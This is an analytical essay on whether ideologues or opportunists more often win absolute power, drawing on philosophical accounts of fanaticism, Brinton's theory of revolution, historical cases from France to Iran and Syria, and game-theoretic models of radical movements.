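# Whether ideologues or opportunists are likelier to win absolute power

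## What separates an ideologue from an opportunist?

Absolute power is control of a state, or of something larger than a state, that no other person or body can check or remove. A prime minister who can lose an election does not have it, nor does a general whose fellow officers can depose him, even if both usually get their way. Stalin had it by the end of the 1930s. People have gained such power through revolutions, coups, civil wars and inheritance, and sometimes by abolishing the limits on an elected office they held.

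An ideologue seeks power mainly to carry out a doctrine and would give up personal advantage for it. An opportunist seeks power mainly for itself or its rewards, and adopts whatever doctrine helps. Writers on politics have long disagreed about which of them is more likely to win absolute power. Some think ideologues are, because people who want to remake the state will work, suffer and kill for that longer than anyone else will. Others think belief mostly gets in the way, and that absolute power goes to those who want it for its own sake.

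An ideologue and an opportunist would choose differently between two offers. Under the first, someone else would carry out the contender's doctrine in full, while he lived and died in obscurity. Under the second, he would rule for life but have to govern by his enemies' programme. The ideologue would take the first offer and the opportunist the second. Most real contenders would want a compromise, so the word "mainly" in the definitions is important. Economists who model elections draw much the same distinction. In *Political Motivations*, Callander (2008) models two-candidate contests in which a candidate cares either about policy or about the perks of office.

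Which type wins is a different question from how long the winner's regime lasts or how many people it kills. The questions are easy to confuse because the ideologues who won are so memorable. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. If that is right, fanatical ideologues have done enormous harm once in power. But this doesn't show that they win power more often, because a type that seldom won could still fill such a list if it killed millions whenever it did.

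### Fanatics, bullies and true believers

Philosophers have written little about ideologues under that name, but more about fanatics. Quassim Cassam's *Fanaticism* starts from a distinction that R. M. Hare drew in 1963 between interests and ideals. An interest is something a person wants, or a means to it. To have an ideal is to think that some kind of thing is pre-eminently good. Hare's fanatic tramples on other people's interests and ideals for the sake of his own ideal, and will also sacrifice his own interests to it. Someone who tramples on others but won't sacrifice his own interests is, Cassam writes, "a bully rather than a fanatic". The difference between an ideologue and an opportunist is almost the same.

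Hare proposed asking a Nazi whether he would still favour the extermination of all Jews if he discovered that he was a Jew himself. The fanatical Nazi replies that in that case he deserves to die as well. This explains what a fanatic is, but it is useless for identifying one, because the answer requires no actual sacrifice and an ambitious man in a Nazi party would readily give it.

Sincerity also isn't enough to make someone a contender for absolute power. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Paul Katsafanas (2019) discusses an account of fanaticism he finds in Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. On this account, a fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuses to submit it to rational criticism, and claims that it has some authority beyond reason. Katsafanas objects that this describes a true believer, who may be harmless. Pope Francis plausibly fitted the description, and he preached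 toleration.

For Katsafanas, a fanatic holds a sacred value, meaning one he refuses to trade for money or other material benefits, and he needs to treat it as sacred to keep his sense of who he is. He identifies with a group that shares the value, and he feels that the value is under threat when other people do not accept it. *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, a later essay by Katsafanas, adds that people with all these features to a high degree tend towards violent intolerance. The sense of threat bears on who seizes states, because a believer whose faith is shaken whenever a neighbour rejects it has a reason to want control over that neighbour, while one who is content to be right in private does not.

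Althaus and co-authors define the fanatic by three characteristics that reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty, about facts and about morals;
- a tribalism that sorts everyone into a holy in-group and an enemy beyond redemption;
- a readiness to do whatever victory takes, however violent.

All three come in degrees. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds the doctrine with less than full certainty and so might still be argued out of it. Martin Luther King, by contrast, had strong and, for his time, radical convictions, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

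This definition identifies dangerous people, as intended, but it doesn't depend on motive. An opportunist can easily meet the condition about violence. Someone gentle and full of doubt meets none of the conditions, but he is still an ideologue if he wants power for the sake of a doctrine. Fanatics are best thought of as an extreme and alarming kind of ideologue.

### Distance, sincerity and means

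In *Quassim Cassam, Extremism*, a review of Cassam's book, Elizabeth Frazer picks out extreme ideology, extreme mindset and extreme methods as three elements of his account of extremism. Arguments about who wins power similarly need to separate how far a person's goals lie from the existing order, how sincerely the person holds them, and how flexible the person is about means.

Radicals differ from moderates in how far their stated goals lie from the existing order, whether or not they believe in those goals. That order varies with time and place. Katsafanas gives the example of the Freedom Riders, who were extremists by the standards of the American South in the 1960s, and of the National Woman's Party, which picketed the White House during the First World War to get women the vote. Few people today would think either group fanatical. A group can also be fanatical in pursuit of values that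 are politically quite moderate, and Katsafanas gives violent environmental groups as an example.

So knowing that someone is a radical does not settle whether he is a believer, though people often argue loosely as if it did. In an invented example, four people, one of each kind, compete for power in a country in upheaval and finish in the order shown in brackets.

| | Ideologue | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
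| Radical | Wants to overturn the existing order and means it (2nd) | Calls for its overthrow because the crowd wants to hear that (1st) |
| Moderate | Believes in modest reform (4th) | Defends the existing order while it pays (3rd) |

Both radicals in this country finish ahead of both moderates, but in each row the opportunist finishes ahead of the ideologue. Radicals can therefore beat moderates even where believers don't beat cynics. A historian who shows that revolutions tend to pass from moderates to radicals has compared the rows but not the columns, and so hasn't shown that ideologues beat opportunists.

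If nearly all radicals are ideologues, then most radicals who win will be ideologues, even though the rare radical opportunist does better. The premise is plausible early in a movement, when radical talk can lead to prison. It becomes less plausible as the movement grows and crowds begin to reward radical talk, which gives opportunists a strong reason to take it up. The most vocal radicals in the month before victory may therefore have quite different motives from the people who said the same things ten years earlier.

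A tactically flexible ideologue has fixed ends but will use almost any means, alliance or delay to reach them. From outside, such a person looks like an opportunist, because both sign pacts with enemies, drop slogans that have stopped working, and wait. William Lloyd Garrison, the American campaigner against slavery, is a mild case. People took his demand for immediate and unconditional emancipation as proof that he would never bargain. Cassam, drawing on Aileen Kraditor's history of the movement, argues that the demand was partly tactical, because the more extreme the abolitionists' position was, the more anyone who wanted to meet them halfway would have to concede. Garrison's followers were also willing to make practical alliances with people who disagreed with them, as long as they did not have to sacrifice their principles.

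Katsafanas observes that the fanatic's failure of reason is usually limited to his goal, which he will not reconsider. He thinks quite sensibly about how to reach it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls the same habit in regimes "pragmatic compartmentalization" and gives the example of Hitler and Stalin, who cooperated for almost two years.

Philosophers' definitions differ here in a way that affects the argument. Cassam includes a pathological refusal to compromise in his definition of a fanatic. His fanatic regards every compromise as "rotten", a word that Avishai Margalit had reserved for agreements that set up or maintain an inhuman regime. Such a person will struggle to assemble allies, but this follows almost from the definition alone. It doesn't show how well ideologues do in general, because the definition excludes the flexible ones.

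### Telling a believer from a performer

An opportunist gains by sounding like a believer. People will risk their lives for a cause but rarely for another man's career, so anyone who needs such followers has to talk about the cause well. *Ideology in civil war* (Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood, 2014) distinguishes armed groups' use of an ideology as an instrument from a real normative commitment to it. Public statements don't reveal the difference, because both kinds of group hand out the same pamphlets, and ambitious people would learn any recognisable way of speaking that sincere people had.

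Knowledge of the doctrine is no better a guide. Katsafanas notes that in interviews, many members of ISIS show remarkably little knowledge of the ideals they are supposed to have given their lives to. But a careerist may know the texts by heart. A shifting doctrine doesn't prove cynicism either. Katsafanas describes Charles Freeman, a nineteenth-century Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier who killed his small daughter because he believed God required it. Freeman had predicted that she would rise on the third day, and when she didn't, he calmly explained that scripture uses the word "day" loosely. His beliefs seem to have changed with whatever he had read or felt in the past few days, but he was clearly sincere.

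Even surveys leave much uncertainty about how many people are true believers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and co-authors) includes a guess that between 5% and 25% of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists. The guess rests partly on a 2023 Pew analysis in which 40% of members believed in feng shui. That belief is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism, but many sincere people hold inconsistent beliefs.

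Three kinds of evidence do better than speeches, and each has its own weakness.

The most familiar evidence of sincerity is a willingness to suffer for a cause before it has won. In 1842 the abolitionist Stephen Foster stood up uninvited at a meeting and began to lecture against slavery. His hearers threw him down a flight of stairs. He went on to lecture elsewhere, including at a Quaker meeting, and met with violence each time. Cassam tells the story to show that such courage is not yet fanaticism, but it serves equally well as evidence of sincerity, because Foster was not seeking any office that could have rewarded him.

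Personal sacrifice is a weak test of whether a would-be dictator is an ideologue, because an opportunist will also make sacrifices for a large enough prize. He will do so whenever the value of the prize, multiplied by how much the sacrifice raises his chance of winning it, exceeds the value of what he gives up. If the prize is absolute power, a few years in prison may be a reasonable investment, particularly if prison makes him famous. Sacrifice is therefore better evidence of belief in a follower who dies at the barricade than in the leader who sent him there. A leader shows belief more clearly by making sacrifices that reduce his chance of victory. ISIS spent resources on holding Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats this as a blunder that only belief explains. That is probably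 right, though ISIS had also named its magazine after the town and would have lost face by leaving.

Even this stricter form of the test can identify believers but not opportunists. Someone who turns down power to keep a doctrine pure is very likely a believer, but someone who accepts power and bends the doctrine may be either an opportunist or a believer who judges the compromise worthwhile.

Private records are the next source of evidence: diaries, letters, minutes and, in a few cases such as Saddam Hussein's, recordings of closed meetings. A leader who mocks in private what he preaches in public reveals that he doesn't believe it. Private statements that match his public ones are weaker evidence of belief, because a dictator's closed meetings still have an audience of subordinates whose loyalty he needs, and he may be performing for them too. No transcript can establish his motive either,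 since a leader can believe his doctrine, repeat it in private, and still want power mainly for the pleasure of having it.

The remaining evidence is how a ruler behaves once his power is secure. While he is still rising, an ideologue and an opportunist would do many of the same things. After he has removed everyone who could remove him, an opportunist has less reason to keep following a creed against his own interests. If the ruler keeps imposing policies that lose him wealth, safety or useful subordinates, and that have no justification except the doctrine, belief is the natural explanation. But dictators seldom feel secure, a creed may still be holding the army together, and a ruinous policy may be a mistake about economics. Power might also have changed the man, in which case his conduct at sixty is poor evidence of what drove him at thirty. The most serious limitation is that this test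 applies only to winners. Finding out whether ideologues win more often requires classifying the losers too, and the only evidence about them is what they did against their own interests and whatever papers survive.

### Dark traits belong to neither type

Ideologues and opportunists may both have what psychologists call dark traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits are matters of degree and describe how a person treats others and regards himself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that many fanatics have committed horrific acts out of sincere moral conviction, without strongly elevated dark traits, and that many people with such traits, such as the serial killer Ted Bundy, had no significant ideology. Some opportunists are not especially wicked and simply enjoy the privileges of high office.

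The dimensions may still be correlated, and among leaders they probably are. Althaus and co-authors think that the heads of fanatical movements almost always score high on dark traits. Narcissism in particular can produce a leader who doesn't fit the definitions well, because his doctrine holds that history has chosen him alone to carry it out. Nazi doctrine did this when Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer is always right. The imaginary bargain then fails, because nobody else can carry out the doctrine and giving up power would betray the cause. There may be no answer to whether such a man is an ideologue or an opportunist.

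### Two meanings of "likelier to win"

Even if someone could sort every contender correctly, "ideologues are likelier to win" could mean either that an ideologue in the running has a better chance than an opportunist, or that whoever wins absolute power will probably be an ideologue. The first claim can be true even when the second is false.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 contenders for power are ideologues and 900 are opportunists. Ideologues are bolder, so 40% of them attempt to take power, compared with 10% of opportunists. Their attempts also succeed more often, at 15% compared with 10%. This means 40 ideologues try and 6 win, while 90 opportunists try and 9 win. An ideologue has a 6% chance of winning and an opportunist has a 1% chance, but 60% of the winners are opportunists because there are so many more of them.

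The general rule is that each type's share of winners is proportional to its share of contenders, times its attempt rate, times its success rate. Write n for the share of contenders, a for the attempt rate and s for the rate at which attempts succeed, with 1 for ideologues and 2 for opportunists:

ideologues' share of winners = (n₁ × a₁ × s₁) ÷ (n₁ × a₁ × s₁ + n₂ × a₂ × s₂)

With the numbers above, the probability that a winner is an ideologue is 0.006 ÷ 0.015, or 40%. Ratios are often easier to work with. Opportunists outnumber ideologues nine to one, but ideologues are four times as likely to try and one and a half times as likely to succeed when they do, so the odds that a winner is an ideologue are 1/9 × 4 × 1.5, or two to three.

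Small changes in who competes can change which group produces most of the winners. If ideologues made up more than one in seven contenders, instead of one in ten, they would be the majority of winners. If fear deterred half of the opportunists who now attempt to take power, the ideologues' share of winners would rise from 40% to 57% with no change in their abilities.

The size of the ideologues' advantage also depends on who is counted. In the imagined country, ideologues make up 10% of the whole pool but 40 of the 130 people who attempt to take power, about 31%. Among those who make an attempt, their advantage over opportunists is three to two, compared with six to one in the whole pool. A study of coups and rebellions that took place will tend to find the smaller advantage because it leaves out people who considered an attempt but never made one.

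Much of the evidence bears on only one of the three factors. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are more likely to attempt a violent seizure of power (a) and plausibly better at carrying one out (s), though Althaus and co-authors offer this as a judgement and do not measure it. The essay also says that most fanatics who reached power did so by coup or revolution, but this describes only how the winners got there, and would be true even if ninety-nine fanatics had failed for each one who succeeded. Its estimate that perhaps 6–12% of the world's population are ideological fanatics is not a value for n, because most of those people will never contend for power.

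Callander found a milder version of the same split in a model of elections. Candidates who want office for its own sake have the advantage, but those who care about policy still win a significant fraction of the time. Winning an election is far from gaining absolute power, and losing candidates are usually safe afterwards, which must affect who chooses to run.

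## Why do radicals often displace moderates in revolutions?

The best-known argument that radicals win revolutions comes from the American historian Crane Brinton. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), he compared the English revolution of the 1640s with the American, French and Russian revolutions. In England, France and Russia, he found that power passed from conservatives to moderates, and then to people he called extremists, who wanted a much sharper break with the old order.

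### Brinton's stages

When the old regime falls, moderates take over its offices. They inherit its debts, its worn-out institutions, and often a war, and people soon blame them for problems they did not create.

Meanwhile, a second centre of power forms alongside the government. Brinton called this dual sovereignty, his translation of the Russian *dvoevlastie*. Two sets of leaders and institutions demand obedience from the same people, and the unofficial set is often better organised. In England, the rival to Parliament was the New Model Army. In France it was the network of Jacobin clubs, and in Russia it was the soviets, local councils of workers, soldiers and peasants. Moderates had once shared control of most of these bodies. But ministers had little time for club meetings, and many moderates thought street politics beneath them, while the radicals kept attending.

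The moderates could suppress the rival body, try to win it back or leave it alone, and they did a little of each. Suppression was awkward because they had promised free speech and free assembly, and many of them believed in both. They also hated to treat recent comrades as enemies. By the time they were frightened enough to ask conservatives for help, the conservatives had emigrated or retired to the country. The moderates caused some of this isolation themselves. In France they passed the Civil Constitution of the Clergy, which had local electors choose priests and bishops, even if those electors were Protestants, Jews or atheists. The law drove devout Catholics into opposition and did not satisfy those who wanted to get rid of the Church.

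Finally, a small, disciplined group uses the rival body to overthrow the government. By Brinton's figures, the New Model Army never had more than 40,000 men in a country of three to five million. The Jacobins numbered at most about 500,000 out of more than twenty million, and the Bolsheviks were less than 1% of Russia's population. He thought this was an advantage, because a small group can decide quickly and keep up a level of devotion that a large one cannot.

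The radicals also benefited because most people grew tired of politics. In Moscow's local elections of June 1917, the moderate Socialist Revolutionaries won 375,000 of 647,000 votes. In September the Bolsheviks won a majority with only 198,000 of 381,000 votes, less than a third of the June total. Brinton concluded that the Bolsheviks had gained mainly because other people stopped voting. But he leaves out that the Bolsheviks had won only about 75,000 votes in June, so they had also won over many people.

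### France, Russia and Iran

The Girondins, who lost power in France in June 1793, had been radicals themselves a year earlier, when they opposed the constitutional monarchists. After the king's trial they decided the revolution had gone far enough. They had also been the keenest supporters of the war with Austria and Prussia, which was now going badly. By then they had lost the Paris Jacobin Club and most of the provincial clubs, and could not rely on the undecided deputies in the Convention, the national assembly.

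Their rivals, the Montagnards, had the support of the clubs and the Paris city government, so they could put armed men on the street. The Girondins had no force in the capital to back their legal claim to govern. On 2 June militiamen and a hostile crowd surrounded the Convention. The deputies marched out to assert their authority, found bayonets at every gate, went back inside and voted to arrest 22 Girondins.

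Russia's Provisional Government, which took office after the February revolution of 1917, would not end the war and could not control the army. The day before ministers took office, the Petrograd soviet had issued Order Number One, which put elected soldiers' committees in charge of weapons and required units to obey the soviet in political matters. Conservatives and many officers then gave up on the revolution, and the soldiers were no more willing to fight than before. Alexander Kerensky, a moderate socialist who became the government's leader in July, tried to suppress the Bolsheviks after a failed rising that month, but people who had just got rid of the Tsar's police objected loudly.

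The Bolsheviks had refused to join any of these governments, so nobody could blame them for the war. They concentrated on the soviets instead, and by autumn they controlled those of Petrograd, Moscow and the main industrial towns. In October they took the capital almost without bloodshed by seizing the press, the telegraph, the banks and the ministries. They had prepared thoroughly. The printers' union, for example, had agreed to check suspicious print jobs with the committee planning the insurrection. But they still lacked a majority, both nationally and in the Constituent Assembly, which Lenin dissolved when it met in January 1918.

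Iran's revolution came more than forty years after Brinton wrote, so it is a useful test. Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the movement against the Shah, appointed Mehdi Bazargan prime minister in February 1979. Bazargan was an engineer and former professor who had worked on the nationalisation of Iranian oil in the early 1950s. He controlled the ministries, but local revolutionary committees, revolutionary courts and the new Revolutionary Guards made arrests and carried out executions without asking him. MERIP's *The Reconstruction Crusade and Class Conflict in Iran* (1983) describes the ruling coalition's main split as between the clergy-led Islamic Republican Party and Bazargan's technocrats, whom their opponents called "the liberals". The split extended even to the Reconstruction Crusade, a rural development organisation. In November students seized the American embassy, Khomeini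 backed them, and Bazargan resigned.

Bazargan could not command the armed men, and he could not bypass Khomeini, because his authority came from Khomeini. Khomeini could appoint a government and also encourage the people who defied it. This fits Brinton's idea of dual sovereignty well, except that Khomeini had authority over both the government and those who defied it.

In Iran, however, the winners were led by Khomeini, who was the revolution's most popular leader before the Shah fell. Nikki Keddie, in *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective*, attributes the Shah's defeat partly to the remarkable unity and organisation of the urban population against him. Not everyone in that coalition wanted a state run by clerics. Philip Marfleet, in *A riot of democracy*, disputes the usual label of "Islamic" revolution and sees in the rising an assertion of workers' power and hostility to imperialism.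 If he is right, the clergy took over a movement that also had other aims, much as the Bolsheviks did. But the clergy were very popular when they did so, so Brinton's emphasis on small numbers does not apply to Iran.

### How general is the pattern?

Brinton chose four successful, well-studied revolutions and warned readers that they were not necessarily typical. He said that anyone extending his conclusions to other revolutions should do so with "caution and humility". America fits the pattern badly even among these four. Its radicals were excellent organisers, and through the first Continental Congress of 1774 they took control of the protest movement from the merchants who had started it. But the lines between moderates and radicals were never as clear as in the other three revolutions, and no radical dictatorship followed.

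The labels are also somewhat circular. Brinton writes of the Girondins, "Whatever their past, they had now become moderates." If a group counts as moderate once a more radical one has overtaken it, then moderates will lose to radicals partly by definition. A fair test would label the groups before anyone knew which would win.

The most radical groups in Brinton's cases lost. Cromwell suppressed the Levellers, who wanted something close to modern democracy, and the Diggers, who wanted common ownership of land. Robespierre sent the Hébertists, who stood to his left, to the guillotine. Brinton dismisses such people as a lunatic fringe. So even on his own evidence, power went to radicals who could run an army or a city, not to those with more extreme demands.

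Moderates have won several revolutions. Germany in 1918–19 is an especially good comparison with Russia because workers' and soldiers' councils formed there too. The moderate Social Democrats led the new government and kept a majority in the councils, and in December 1918 a national congress of councils voted for early parliamentary elections. When radicals rose in Berlin in January, the government crushed them with the help of the army and right-wing volunteers. Unlike Kerensky, the Social Democrats kept control of the councils, the rival centre of power, and were willing to use force against the left. In Portugal, after officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, radical soldiers and Communists gained influence for over a year, even though the Socialists came first in a free election in April 1975. That November, moderate officers put down a revolt by radical troops.

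The revolutions of 1989 in Central Europe departed even further from Brinton's pattern. Poland's Communist government negotiated a partly free election with the trade union Solidarity, which won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Hungary's rulers also negotiated a transition to free elections. In Czechoslovakia, after weeks of demonstrations, a parliament still dominated by Communists elected the dissident playwright Václav Havel president.

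The winners in 1989 were moderate in a limited sense. They bargained with the old rulers, although ending one-party rule was itself a radical change. No group with more extreme aims displaced them. It helped that the new governments had no war to fight and no rival armed body to face, that they held free elections within about a year, and that Moscow declined to send troops. Brinton's sequence may therefore need particular conditions, above all a rival organisation that can use force and a government too weak to stop it. This reading is plausible but unproven, since it rests on a handful of cases.

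Historians who still defend the pattern have narrowed it. In *The Anatomy of Revolution Revisited*, Bailey Stone keeps the structure of Brinton's book but leaves out America, comparing only England, France and Russia. He also drops Brinton's comparison of revolution to a fever. He attributes the pattern to foreign and domestic pressures on government that grew more severe together, and he criticises earlier theorists, particularly Theda Skocpol, for leaving too little room for people's choices. His theory therefore covers only three great revolutions that took place under severe pressure.

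### Why people in the middle stay at home

Economists and political scientists have tried to explain the radicals' advantage with formal models. Under the median voter theorem, a standard result about elections, parties competing for support should move towards the centre of opinion. *Why Civil Wars are Fought By Extremists* (2020) drops the assumption that supporting a party requires almost no sacrifice. In a civil war, supporters can be killed, so people will join only if they have enough to gain.

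Suppose that opinion runs from 0 to 1, that rival groups stand at 0.25 and 0.75, and that joining a group lowers a person's payoff by 0.3. Each person is worse off the further the winner stands from his own view, so he gains the difference between his distances from the two groups if his preferred side wins instead of the other. Someone at 0.3 is 0.05 away from one group and 0.45 from the other. He gains 0.4, more than the 0.3 he loses by joining, so he joins. Someone at 0.45 would gain only 0.1, so he does not join.

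For anyone at a point x between 0.25 and 0.5, the gain is

(0.75 − x) − (x − 0.25) = 1 − 2x

This is more than 0.3 only if x is below 0.35. People on the other side likewise join only if x is above 0.65. If opinion is evenly spread, the 30% of people in the middle take no part. If the burden of joining rises to 0.4, the group that stays out grows to 40%.

A group in this example can be too extreme. The group at 0.25 would gain supporters by moving to 0.35, because it would then attract people up to 0.4. But if the rivals came within 0.3 of each other, nobody would gain enough to make joining worthwhile, and both groups would lose their fighters. When joining requires a large sacrifice, the groups therefore stay apart, though they may still gain something by moving a little towards the centre.

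The arithmetic also assumes that each person weighs the whole gain from victory against what he would personally lose by taking part. In a large movement one extra fighter hardly ever changes the result, so a purely calculating person might stay at home however extreme his views. *Radicalism in Mass Movements* (Chen and Suen, 2019) deals with this by assuming that followers get an extra psychological reward from having taken part in a success they wanted. That is a reasonable assumption about revolutionaries, but it means that the explanation does not rest only on ordinary gains and losses.

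Moderates may stay out of a conflict even when they far outnumber radicals. Klose and Kovenock (2012), in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, model a conflict as an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays his bid. Suppose a centrist stands between two radicals at opposite ends, and each of the three values his own victory at 1. A radical values the centrist's victory at 0.5 and the other radical's at 0.25, while the centrist values either radical's victory at 0.5. A radical would therefore bid up to 0.75 to stop the other radical, but the centrist would bid at most 0.5 to stop either one.

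In equilibrium, each radical bids a random amount between 0 and 0.75, and the centrist bids nothing. If the centrist bid 0.5, he would beat both radicals about 44% of the time, for an expected benefit of only 0.22. Adding more centrists leaves this equilibrium in place. Nobody fights for a centrist victory, even though it would be worth 2 to the three of them together, compared with 1.75 for a radical's victory.

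This result depends on the assumption that the side that spends the most always wins. Klose and Kovenock show that the balance of spending between centrists and radicals can change if each side's chance of winning is instead proportional to what it spends, as in a lottery. Real revolutions involve plenty of luck, so the assumption probably overstates the centrists' weakness.

### Why leaders make radical demands

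A leader who only wanted to win might still prefer a radical programme. *Extremism in revolutionary movements* (Shadmehr, 2015) models a leader who picks whatever agenda makes a revolution most likely, while citizens decide how much effort to give. In the model, extremists have a disproportionate influence on the agenda. Suppose a mild programme attracts 1,000 people who each give an hour a week, while a radical one attracts only 200 people who each give ten hours. The radical programme gets twice as much work from a fifth as many supporters.

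Shadmehr finds that repression makes the agenda more radical when the government raises the penalty for even the slightest involvement. This is probably because half-hearted supporters leave first, so the leader has less to lose by ignoring them. Rulers then have to choose between a likely moderate revolution and an unlikely extreme one. Competition between revolutionary leaders can also make their agendas more extreme.

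Chen and Suen explain how radicals can take over a movement and weaken it. A movement's leaders know how bad the situation is, but ordinary citizens have to guess, and they suspect that a radical leader will exaggerate. To be believed when things really are bad, such a leader has to demand more than he would if citizens knew the facts. He then loses moderate supporters, which makes the movement less likely to succeed.

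A radical agenda also drives moderates out of the leadership. Suppose people are spread evenly on a scale of radicalism from 0 to 1. Everyone above 0.4 joins the leadership, and the person in the middle of that group, at 0.7, sets the agenda. If this agenda puts off everyone below 0.5, the middle moves to 0.75 and the demands become more radical again. Leaders keep quitting until the least radical one left is just willing to stay. A harsher penalty for leading makes more moderates quit at the start, which makes the agenda more radical and drives out still more of them.

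Chen and Suen see this process in Beijing in 1989. Early on, protesters asked for fairer news coverage and for details of a senior official's golf expenses. Leaders who favoured compromise then lost their positions or drifted away. By the end of May the remaining leaders were demanding an end to martial law and to all press censorship, while fewer and fewer students stayed in Tiananmen Square. The army crushed the movement within days. Radicals had displaced moderates, as Brinton would have expected, but they did not win power. A historian who studies only successful revolutions will miss cases like this and may overestimate how much radical leadership helps.

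Being radical can sometimes help a leader win support. Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Vanguards in Revolution*, model a group of professional revolutionaries who must move first, without knowing how good life after the revolution will be. A more radical group will revolt on weaker evidence, so citizens learn less from its decision to act and are less likely to follow. But if life under the existing regime is bad enough, even moderate citizens prefer leaders who will revolt whatever the evidence, so a radical leader may owe his position to followers who do not share his goals. The paper suggests that this could explain why Khomeini's support rose so sharply, at the expense of more moderate opponents, in the years just before the Shah fell.

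Moderates may also fight back if the radicals alarm them enough. Gratton and Klose (2017), in *Moderating Conflicts with Radical Hardliners*, model a moderate faction between two extremist ones. Each decides whether to fight. A faction that fights alone wins, and if two fight, each has an even chance. Suppose that fighting takes 1 unit of utility from a faction, and that victory is worth 1.65 units to the moderates and 1.7 to each extremist faction. In one equilibrium, the moderates stay out and each extremist faction fights with a probability of about 47%.

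Now suppose that more radical leaders take over both extremist factions. Victory becomes worth 1.8 to the extremists, who already disliked every outcome but their own, and 2.6 to the moderates, who have much more to fear than before. In the only equilibrium that remains, the moderates fight and the extremists don't. Gratton and Klose offer Italy as a possible example. In the early 1980s, after a decade of terrorism from left and right, parties that had been outside government joined coalitions and the unions firmly supported legality. The effect occurs only if fighting would hurt the extremists enough to deter them. When fighting does little harm to those who take part, more radical leaders produce more conflict.

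### Radical positions and sincere radicals

These models help explain why radical positions win, but they leave open whether the leaders who take those positions are sincere. Shadmehr's leader cares only about making a revolution succeed and chooses the agenda for that purpose, as an opportunist might. Chen and Suen's leaders care about policy, as ideologues do. Both kinds of leader can make radical demands, so we can't tell from the demands which kind is making them.

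Brinton wrote that a leader at the height of a revolution needed some fanatical idealism, or at least "the ability to act the part" of a fanatic. A few men, such as Joseph Fouché in France, took part in terror to save themselves, but Brinton thought the great leaders were sincere. In his view, only a sincere extremist could kill people out of love for humanity without being paralysed by the contradiction.

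This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cynic who did not care about humanity would feel no contradiction. Brinton also thought that even the most ambitious hypocrite could hardly use the language of the revolution so convincingly, but the hypocrites historians can identify are mostly those who used it badly.

Followers also have trouble telling whether a leader's convictions are real, and they may want better evidence than speeches. *Revolutionary leaders and the punishment of critics* (Sander, 2024) models leaders who provoke the regime into punishing them because punishment can show citizens that they are sincere. But an opportunist may also accept prison if the prize is large enough, so punishment can still mislead followers.

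## How can shared conviction strengthen a movement?

A rebel movement usually has little money, no courts to enforce its agreements, and a government trying to kill its members. Its leaders have to persuade people to fight, keep out recruits who would desert or sell information, and convince the public that they would govern better than the current rulers. Barbara Walter's *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017) argues that an extreme ideology can help with all of this.

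Walter, a political scientist, wanted to explain why Salafi jihadist groups such as ISIS had attracted more recruits, foreign fighters and money than moderate rebels in the civil wars since 2003. Salafi jihadists want to establish a caliphate across national borders by force, which most Muslims do not support. She counts a group as extreme if it is radical, meaning that its position is far from majority opinion among the people it wants to govern.

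### When extremism pays

Walter's theory has three kinds of people. Political entrepreneurs want to win the war and hold power. Ideologues want to build their perfect society. Moderate citizens, who are the majority, want to survive, end up on the winning side and live under policies they can accept. An entrepreneur can gain from an extreme doctrine without believing it, because it attracts ideologues, who will join a weak movement and fight hard. Their early victories then show moderates who is winning, which attracts even those who dislike the doctrine.

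She expects this to work best when several groups are competing for the same recruits, when leaders and recruits know little about each other, and when the country's institutions are too weak to restrain whoever takes power. Otherwise, she expects most people to prefer groups with views close to their own.

Syria, Iraq and Somalia met these conditions. Syria had four major Sunni factions, and Iraq and Somalia had three each. ISIS had no deep roots in Iraqi or Syrian society. Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, formed ten months after the uprising began and had to catch up with groups that people already knew. None of the three countries had much rule of law. By 2016, Salafi jihadists made up about 70% of the major militant groups in Syria, half of those in Somalia and 35% of those in Iraq. Walter's summary of her argument, *Why moderate Muslims come to support extremist groups* (Good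 Authority, 2017), adds that the jihadists in Syria and Somalia won more battles early in the wars.

Shia groups are a useful comparison because they fought in some of the same wars and under the same weak institutions. There were far fewer of them, they were home-grown, and they did not radicalize as much, which is what Walter's theory predicts. But other differences, such as Iran's support for Shia militias, could also explain this.

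The number of groups is also a poor measure of success, since one large group can matter more than ten small ones. Walter mentions in a footnote that Ahrar al-Sham, a Syrian group that moved between Salafi and more moderate positions, was considered stronger than ISIS or Jabhat al-Nusra in size, sophistication and political influence. This is a problem for a theory about the advantages of being extreme. She replies that ISIS and al-Qaeda organised earlier and had an existing network of devoted followers abroad.

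Polls support Walter's view that the extremists did not need a radical public. In 2013, 91% of Muslims in Iraq said that suicide bombing was unjustified, and a later survey found that 99% of Muslims in Lebanon had an unfavourable opinion of ISIS. But there were no polls in Syria, and war may have changed opinions there. Rich donors in the Gulf and a greater willingness to use brutality could also explain the jihadists' success, and Walter accepts that some such factors almost certainly played a part. In an earlier blog post, *Why Extremists Thrive During Civil Wars*, she stressed steady financing and the organisational skills that Islamists learned during decades underground, both of which would help a group even if its leaders had no ideological convictions.

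Krcmaric (2018), in *Article Review 95*, agrees with Walter that rebel leaders can benefit from an extreme ideology but asks how anyone knows that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which Walter covers in only one paragraph. Walter never defines "advantage" but seems to mean better recruits and more money. ISIS and al-Qaeda had both, but their ideology also made them targets for American drones, which killed many of their leaders.

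Later events have strengthened this objection. ISIS lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019. Jabhat al-Nusra changed its name in 2016, broke publicly with al-Qaeda, and then merged with other groups to form Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. Walter reports that its leaders did this partly to avoid American air strikes. In December 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. The group that won had recruited as an extreme movement and then moved towards the centre, as either an opportunist or a tactically flexible ideologue might.

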